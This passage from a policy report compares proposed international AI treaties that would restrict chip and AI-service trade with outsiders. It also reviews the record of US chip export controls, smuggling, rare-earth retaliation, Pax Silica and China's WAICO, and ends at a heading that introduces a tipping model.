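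They also suggested a way to make sure that members carry out the threat. After some lead time, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own laws to qualify for certification. Under most treaties, each party may prefer to let the others bear the cost of punishing outsiders. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with outsiders could become an outsider itself and lose its trade with members. Trager and colleagues point out that states would then have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the rules. They could still do so. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt India, and certification would not stop members from making a similar deal for a powerful friend.

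O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) put more weight on rewards. Members would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits, and keep dangerous AI away from non-members by controlling exports of chips, cloud computing and AI models. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms.

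Poorer members could choose from benefits such as subsidised access to AI models, computing power of their own, or cash. These would compensate them for accepting the safety rules, much as the Multilateral Fund did under the Montreal Protocol. But O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips or models, then leave the treaty and keep them. Aid under the Montreal Protocol carried less of this risk, because equipment designed to avoid using CFCs is not much use for making them.

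O'Keefe did not settle whether China should be a member. China was trying to build a chip industry that did not depend on the United States and its allies. O'Keefe thought that if China succeeded, the agreement would be seriously weaker without it.

### Who has to join first

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with the countries that supply the most advanced AI chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would sign a Secure Chips Agreement, promising not to export large quantities of these chips to any state that fails to meet international safeguards. A new agency would set the safeguards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

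A small group of states could control trade in AI chips more easily than trade in nuclear items. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield expected the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

The suppliers would work up to the trade restriction in four phases. They would first register each advanced chip, then track who is responsible for it and carry out random audits. Next they would require security features on the chips, such as a way to verify a chip's location. In the last phase, when they should be able to detect smuggling, they would withhold chips from states that had not joined the new agency. Until then, the agreement itself would put little pressure on states to join. Belfield's plan would build on existing American export controls on chips.

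In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, drafted a treaty with a more drastic aim. It would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do it safely. The researchers believe such an AI could cause human extinction, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

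This treaty would begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would form the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Other states could join the council later, but MIRI's *Summary*, from 2026, says the council may never have more than these two members.

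*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rule on chip sales but a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats, and all the parties would elect the other ten. A state deciding whether to join would have more influence under this version, but the United States and China would have less assurance against being outvoted.

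Another proposal from 2025 is for middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to build superintelligence or persuade the superpowers to stop. It assumes that neither superpower will join at first. Without an agreement, a middle power may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner of the race respects its sovereignty. Under the proposal, the middle powers would form a coalition, restrict trade with outsiders, and press them to accept inspections and limits on AI like those in MIRI's draft.

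The middle-powers agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. At current exchange rates, the European Union and India would together roughly meet both conditions. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put some pressure on the superpowers but low enough to reach without one of them. Until the agreement took effect, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking a superpower or giving up much.

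The Montreal Protocol's threshold measured consumption of the chemicals that the treaty controlled. GDP and population are much rougher measures of power over AI. A group could reach 20 per cent of both without including an important chip supplier, and it then could not carry out a threat to withhold chips. The European Union and India would at least have ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The 20 per cent threshold is also far below half of world trade, the minimum for tipping in Barrett and Dannenberg's model when outsiders retaliate.

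### The designs beside the Montreal Protocol

| Agreement | Who joins first | What outsiders lose | What members receive | Threshold for starting | Penalties beyond trade | Outsider that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Large consumers of CFCs | Trade in the chemicals and some products containing them | Trade; aid and extra time for developing countries | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | None for outsiders | Can trade if a meeting of the parties agrees |
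| Certification plan (2023) | Any willing group | Sales of goods made with AI; supplies of chips | Trade; help with monitoring; safe AI technology | A small group could start | Loss of certification | Can seek certification |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | United States and democratic allies | Chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | Choice of AI access, computing power or cash | No figure | Expulsion of members that break the rules | May get access on members' terms |
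| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-supplying states | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | Continued supply of chips | No figure, but needs the suppliers | Possible remote controls on chips | Can buy chips if the agency finds it compliant |
| MIRI draft | United States and China | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Supervised use of AI chips; technical aid | No figure | Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | No general exemption |
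| Middle-powers agreement | Countries other than the superpowers | AI hardware and software; sales of AI services | Trade within the group; shared risk of retaliation | 20% of world GDP and of population | Sanctions, rising to full economic isolation | Avoids the rising penalties but not the basic trade restrictions |

Only the middle-powers agreement has a numerical minimum participation clause like Montreal's. MIRI's draft has a similar effect because it names its founders, so neither the United States nor China would have to act before the other. The Secure Chips Agreement would do little until the main suppliers had joined, but its text sets no minimum, so a government that joined early would have to judge whether enough others would follow.

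### What members would give up

The proposals would require very different sacrifices. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared the training run sizes, measured in arithmetic operations, at which various proposals would start to regulate AI. These thresholds range from 10²¹ operations to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. The threshold in Trager and colleagues' plan is 10²⁴.

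MIRI's draft also sets a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but it would ban parties from training any model above it and require approval for any run above 10²². According to MIRI, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, over ten times the limit. The certification plan would require a country with a leading AI company to regulate it, whereas MIRI's draft would require the company to stop building more advanced general-purpose models. The same loss of trade might therefore persuade a country to join the certification plan but not MIRI's agreement.

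Parties would also have to gather AI chips into monitored facilities. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would have 120 days to find these chips, move them if necessary and register them. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models, but inspectors would have continuous access.

The agreement also has a political drawback for countries other than the founders. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any training run between the two limits, anywhere in the world. In return, the founders would pay the agreement's regular budget, whereas every party would contribute in the version with the larger council. A small country would therefore pay less under MIRI's treaty but have almost no control over it.

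MIRI's draft would restrict technology trade even between members. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council. A factory can produce chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues worried that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The precaution is sensible, but it makes joining less attractive to a country that mainly wants to make its own chips.

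### Three ways to cut off an outsider

Denying chips to an outsider works slowly, because the outsider keeps the chips it already has. Suppose an outsider and a party each own 100,000 chips, and a fifth of the original chips wear out each year. After two years without imports, the outsider has 60,000 left. If the party increases its stock by half each year, it has 225,000 by then, and many of these are newer and faster. Belfield thinks chips improve so quickly that stockpiling them is a poor defence.

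Denying chips to an outsider can also make the parties safer even if it never joins, because it makes it harder for the outsider to train dangerous models. This makes the threat more credible, much as the fear of leakage did for Montreal's bans. But an outsider may respond by making its own chips, as South Korea did with CFCs before it joined. Belfield acknowledges this, and expects smuggling and a search for training methods that need fewer chips. He notes that export controls already create the same incentives.

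Denying AI services takes effect faster. A company can close a foreign customer's account at once, and can reopen it just as quickly if the customer's government joins. Cutting off access to a finished AI model mainly hurts the businesses that rely on it. Cutting off rented computing power in a remote data centre can also stop the outsider from training models there. Neither stops the outsider from using its own chips to run a model it has already downloaded.

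MIRI's draft would let outsiders keep renting chips in party states, where inspectors could see how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues say parties could go further and cut off outsiders' access to both rented chips and AI models. Leaving these services open has a safety advantage, since an outsider that rents chips has less need to own any. But it also weakens the pressure to join, because a country that wants only to use AI, not build it, could get most of what it needs while staying outside the treaty.

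That allowance also depends on existing models being fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious these models could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI has since done a growing share of the research at leading companies, so parties would now have more reason to control what outsiders do with rented chips.

Refusing an outsider's AI services pressures countries that sell AI. A country that only buys AI would lose nothing, while the United States or China could lose many foreign customers. Import restrictions are therefore especially useful to the middle powers, which have few AI chips to withhold. The restrictions would also hurt the middle powers' own people and businesses, who might have to give up the best models available.

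In an essay on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI also recommends banning imports of those countries' AI services. One reason is that foreign companies with no safety rules to follow could undercut companies in party states. The draft agreement's article on chips restricts only sales to outsiders, so parties would need another rule to stop purchases from them.

Trager and colleagues' import ban goes much further, because it covers goods made with AI as well as AI services. It would be as hard to enforce as the Montreal parties' abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, since a shirt shows no trace of the AI that helped design it. Certifying whole countries would help, because customs officers could accept any goods from them. For goods from uncertified countries, officers would have to trust the seller's word or assume that AI was involved. As more industries use AI, assuming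 its involvement would come close to banning all trade with those countries, which would be a severe threat but expensive to carry out.

### Outsiders that comply and members that leave

Belfield's agreement would have an exemption much like Montreal's. A state could buy chips after the agency found it compliant, and a state that failed could improve and ask again. But in the last phase of the plan, the suppliers would withhold chips from states that did not take part in the agency. A state might therefore have to join the agency to prove its compliance, even without signing the chip agreement.

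MIRI's draft is stricter. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that avoided large training runs but refused inspectors would have no way to prove its restraint. The draft creates a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-parties, which leaves room for exceptions but gives no state a right to one. This could be a legal weakness, because the WTO's rulings on shrimp favoured rules that accept comparable protection by other countries. The parties might have to rely on the security exception instead.

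Taiwan would need special treatment under such a treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. The version on the book's website suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If other states could use the same arrangement, it would work much like Montreal's exemption.

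A state would lose more by leaving MIRI's agreement than by never joining. During a required 12-month notice period, it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that left the Montreal Protocol would lose trade but keep its factories. MIRI's stricter rule would help keep a small group of members from leaving, but it might also deter a government that was unsure about joining. The other parties also could not count on a departing state to cooperate. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

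The draft's penalties beyond trade apply to any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it is a party. They include asset restrictions and visa bans, with military force as a last resort. The middle-powers agreement would tie each penalty to a particular kind of dangerous AI research, so outsiders would know in advance what would trigger it. Members would also act together, which would spread any retaliation among them. A small country with no AI industry would face only the basic trade restrictions, while one racing towards superintelligence could eventually lose nearly all its trade with members.

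### Why the designers expect membership to grow

Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading AI companies to join so that those companies can keep their foreign customers, and other countries to join for better access to the technology. Smaller governments could also ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them. Companies under strict rules at home would want the same rules for their foreign competitors, a motive that may have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol. A small group could also improve the chances of a wider agreement, since it could go ahead by itself if broader talks failed.

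Belfield's argument relies more on fear of leakage. Countries that had accepted costly safety rules would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", whose weak rules would attract AI companies as a tax haven attracts money. Once the suppliers had acted, other countries would want to join to keep their access to chips, even if they had opposed the agreement. However, Belfield expects some resentment. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might object to conditions set by the countries that make them.

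Scher and colleagues at MIRI think the United States and China together could attract nearly every other state. They expect many governments to join once they understand the danger. For the rest, they point out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both founders. Joining should also get cheaper over time, because the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring and each new member would leave one fewer outsider to watch.

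This argument assumes that the two main rivals have already agreed, which is the hardest step. Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither was worried enough to do so. They suggest that the two governments start with smaller measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and move towards binding limits as their concern grows. Trade restrictions would do little during these early stages, but would later help to recruit other countries or stop them from undermining a deal that the superpowers already wanted.

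The middle-powers proposal offers a way to reach the superpowers through trade, in roughly these steps:

1. Enough middle powers join to meet the 20 per cent thresholds, and the trade restrictions begin.
2. Each new member makes it more valuable to be inside the group and more costly to be outside it.
3. Eventually the group is so large that a superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining.
4. When one superpower joins, the other faces isolation from the rest of the world and joins too.

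The third step uses the rivalry between the superpowers, which most of the other plans treat as an obstacle. But a superpower that joined would have to stop pursuing superintelligence before it could be sure that its rival would too. The designers believe the plan could succeed through trade and diplomacy if it started early enough. They warn that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that came to think superintelligence was within reach and would bring it total victory.

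## The record of chip controls and technology clubs

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the longest, though imperfect, real test of the threat behind most draft AI agreements. The United States wanted to slow a rival down, and China could not regain access to the chips by signing an agreement, so we cannot infer from its behaviour how it would respond to an offer of treaty membership. The controls are better evidence of whether a supplier will maintain a restriction that reduces its sales, how many chips get through anyway, and how a powerful target retaliates. The United States has also set conditions for other countries that want its chips, and those governments could gain access by changing their behaviour.

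### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issues the chip rules. American policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences, which it normally refused, to sell China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to slower chips, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate |
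| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need, and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Published the diffusion rule, which would have limited sales to most countries |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Abandoned the diffusion rule |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200, for 25 per cent |
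| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips, and required licences for five more countries |

The first rule applied only to chips that could exchange data with one another above a certain speed. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, soon slowed the connections on one of its chips and sold that version to China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to chips like the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has plenty of fast memory.

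In about eight months, the United States went from banning the H20 chip to approving the H200, which has more than six times its peak computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in place of the presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence. It limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American ones.

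The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 per cent share of chip sales to China as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing. This gives the government a financial reason not to restore the ban, since it would lose $2.5 billion in revenue on $10 billion of sales. A treaty that sold such exceptions would raise revenue but attract few members, because a state could pay for access to chips instead of joining.

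China was slow to accept renewed access to Nvidia's chips. After H20 sales resumed in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China. A government trying to build its own chip industry may see imports as a threat to that industry, which would make the promise of renewed access a weak reward.

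### The diffusion rule and its three groups

The Biden administration published the diffusion rule in its last days in office. It divided the world as follows:

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, plus small orders and sales to approved companies |
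| Third | China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo | Practically none |

A government in the middle group could double its country's limit to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. This is the closest any American policy has come to the bargain in the draft treaties. The limit was low enough to matter, since Elon Musk's xAI had put 100,000 chips in a single data centre in 2024.

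The rule angered friendly countries. It put ten members of the European Union in the first group and the other 17 in the middle one, although they share a single market. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and complained that the rule treated dozens of countries as second-class partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that the government had never enforced the rule.

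So nobody found out whether the offer would have worked. A government that had started tightening its own controls in February to earn the higher limit would have learned in May that the limit no longer existed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. A ratified treaty that required a year's notice of withdrawal would have been harder to drop than an agency's regulation.

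Bargaining with individual countries has produced clearer results. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American chips but had close ties to Chinese suppliers. Under pressure from Washington, it agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, China's largest technology manufacturer, and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In November 2025, the United States approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Denying chips can evidently change a third country's behavior, but G42 gave up suppliers it could replace for chips it couldn't get elsewhere. Halting AI development would be a far larger sacrifice.

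The controls on chipmaking equipment contain something like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the United States claimed authority over some equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. It exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it trusted to run similar controls. The exemption let companies there follow their own governments' rules, and it avoided a dispute with the allies whose cooperation the United States most needed.

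### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It also found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

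The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, summarises what reporters have found in McGuire (2026), *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In late 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a newly formed Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

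Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Selling chips to Aivres was legal because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling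 alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). McGuire thinks the most important thing to learn from the hearings was how many chips had reached China or its shell companies, but Huang did not give a number.

By then the government had tightened the rules. Under the regulation of November 2026, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to supply these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. They don't need one if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report the sale.

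The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Such warnings can change behaviour. In July 2025, while Washington was considering limits on Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. A treaty that restricts trade with non-parties needs similar rules, because a party that resells chips to them can undo everyone else's ban.

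The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text of the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen another agency write the bureau's rules. The rule came as lawmakers were widely expected to investigate how the administration had handled diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

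Congress may make the controls harder to reverse by putting them into law. A president can drop a regulation with an announcement, as happened to the diffusion rule, but needs Congress to repeal a law. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would codify restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban selling China the immersion lithography machines it still buys from the Dutch company ASML.

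### What China makes for itself

Huawei is also China's leading maker of AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Both figures are forecasts, and neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a count.

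Some of that output depended on a gap in the controls. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's chips, ordered through intermediaries. The November 2026 rule makes such orders harder to place by giving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to prove that a design is harmless.

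A Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025 projected that the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would equal 5 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The projected ratio falls even though Huawei makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's output grows faster. Equipment controls contribute to this by keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so Chinese factories need more steps to make each chip and waste more chips.

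A country with 5 per cent of its rival's computing power cannot compete for long in selling AI to the world. But 200,000 Huawei chips still provide thousands of times the computing power that MIRI's draft treaty would let anybody keep outside monitored facilities. A restriction can therefore put an outsider at a severe commercial disadvantage and still leave it with more than enough chips to be dangerous.

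The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that the controls helped domestic chipmakers grow faster and weakened Nvidia's position in China. Chips are far harder to make than CFCs, so suppliers have more time before the target can replace them, but the target's chipmakers gain experience each year the controls last.

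### Rare earths

China can also withhold materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and electronics. The United States tightened its chip controls on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Factories in several countries soon ran short, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and other goods, then lifted those restrictions in July as magnet exports resumed. It also allowed sales of the H20 chip again that month. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the chips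 were part of the deal on magnets.

The second round went further. In late September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October, China said it would require licences for more rare earths, and for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. When Trump met President Xi Jinping three weeks later, both sides agreed to suspend their new measures for a year, and the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods.

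China won a pause in one set of export controls and probably helped secure its own access to the H20 chip. It did not get Blackwell chips or an end to the 2022 controls. Because China was responding to tariffs as well as chip controls, nobody can say exactly which concession each threat led to.

The value of the trade was a poor guide to the strength of the threat. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024. Barrett and Dannenberg's model assumes that outsiders retaliate by taxing the same trade, with equal losses on each side. China instead chose a cheap material that the United States could not quickly replace. A chip agreement that included both countries would not face this response, but if the United States alone led the agreement, all its members, including those in Europe and Asia, would have to expect it.

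### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

Pax Silica, an American-led group, is the closest existing thing to an AI club that penalizes outsiders. It aims to secure the chips, minerals, energy and equipment that AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists the seven governments that signed the group's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

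India signed in February 2026, a month after the American ambassador said it would be invited, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to join that week.

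Joining was easy because the declaration is not binding. In January the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, observed that it had no mechanism for carrying out its principles. Members can share in AI investments and cooperate on supply chains. They can also expect help with shipping through a scheme called Pax Pass, which IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) describes as a system for checking valuable AI cargo, starting in Panama.

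The group also asks its members for quite different commitments from those in a safety treaty. In June, 35 countries signed a companion statement that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. The group's rapid growth therefore does not show that states would join a club that required them to restrain their own companies.

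In July 2026, President Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any country can join. Kazakhstan signed up for it as well. The following month, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 countries that Washington would exclude any that also joined China's framework. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* quotes the letter's central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The State Department declined to comment on the leak.

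A state could lose its place in Pax Silica for joining the other group, whatever it did about AI at home. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a state could avoid the trade restrictions by controlling CFCs. Making membership depend on loyalty is a poor way to solve a shared problem, because it pushes states that might cooperate with both sides to choose one.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* relayed reports that Washington had asked it to choose between them, but it did not give way quickly. In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explained that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, still described it as a partner of both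 in November.

Kazakhstan has bargaining power because it could supply minerals that Pax Silica's members want, so excluding it would hurt them too. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) says its dual membership had alarmed Washington. The threat may have discouraged others, since no second country is known to have joined both groups. But some may have had no interest in WAICO, and the CSIS reported in September that many middle powers were joining every available initiative in AI regulation.

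In mid-November, the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco, proposing closer coordination on sensitive technologies and supply chains. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed at first. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive blocs". Membership can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports large demonstrations in the Philippines against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

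Singapore's experience may matter more to a government thinking of joining. It was a founding signatory, yet in the same week as the San Francisco declaration the United States put it on the list of countries that need licences for AI chips. Washington had good reasons to worry about diversion through Singapore, but membership did not protect Singapore's access to the most valuable thing the club's leader sells. Pax Silica's declaration does not guarantee members access to chips, whereas governments knew that joining the Montreal Protocol would keep their trade in CFCs open.

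### AI services and open-weight models

American companies have also cut off Chinese users' access to their AI models. OpenAI blocked users in China in July 2024, and Chinese competitors immediately offered them discounts and help with switching. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and had trained their own models on the answers.

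Some customers no longer need a foreign account because they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The maker cannot take back the copies. The Next Web reports that cheap Chinese models of this kind have been taking business from American companies, and that one was approaching OpenAI and Anthropic in ability. China built WAICO's appeal around open-weight models. If a country only wants to use AI, exclusion from American services does much less harm when it has a good free model.

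Open models are an incomplete substitute because running them still takes chips. A business with a few hundred users needs only a handful, but a country that wants to offer AI to millions of people needs a large data centre, and probably foreign chips to fill it. The best open models also may not stay open. China has considered limiting foreign access to its strongest models, which would let it threaten outsiders with the loss of that access.

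Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally, by renting chips abroad. Until November 2026, a company that could not buy an advanced chip could often use the same chip over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. The new American rule blocks much of this renting but exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also relies on data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which Nvidia apparently failed to do with Megaspeed.

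### Whether chips are still a chokepoint

Chatham House argues that controlling chips is no longer enough to control AI. Smuggling pays well and is hard to stop. Developers can get more from each chip through better algorithms and model designs. Countries also gain as much from using small, cheap models widely as from building the largest one. The main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models came close to the best American ones at much lower cost.

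DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. It trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell legally for a year. The episode shows how much a loophole can weaken controls, but not what the company could have done without those chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The company later tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips and, according to the Financial Times, had to go back to Nvidia's.

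Chinese buyers also paid smugglers and rented computers abroad, and Chinese negotiators reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on fast memory. These efforts suggest that China could not easily replace the restricted technology. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different effects of the controls. Controls have raised the cost of computing power in China and reduced its supply, but they have not kept Chinese companies far behind the frontier of AI, because better methods spread quickly and make up for some of the missing chips. If reproducing a leading model takes a tenth as much computing power after a year or two, a country with a twentieth of the chips can follow at a distance, though it will struggle to lead or to serve as many users.

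Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on large training runs, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use advanced models. Evading all of them at once would be much harder than smuggling chips. But these controls would have to cover many countries, since evaders look for gaps between national rules. American or Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so the controls would last only as long as Washington or Beijing was willing to maintain them.

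## Applying the tipping model to AI chips and services

Barrett and Dannenberg's five-state model can roughly test whether denying AI chips and services to states outside a treaty would lead them to join. Nobody has measured the model's parameters for AI, so the numbers here are illustrative. They show how much the result depends on the value of the trade and on the temptation to keep developing AI, but they cannot forecast what a government would do.

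In this version, a state that joins the treaty holds back from developing dangerous AI. The term b − c is what a state loses for each partner with which it stops trading AI chips and services. Smuggling and domestically made chips reduce this loss by replacing some of the trade. The free-riding gain, α − β, is what a state gains by continuing to develop AI while others hold back. It includes profits and military power, minus the safety the state would have gained from its own restraint.

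### The five states again

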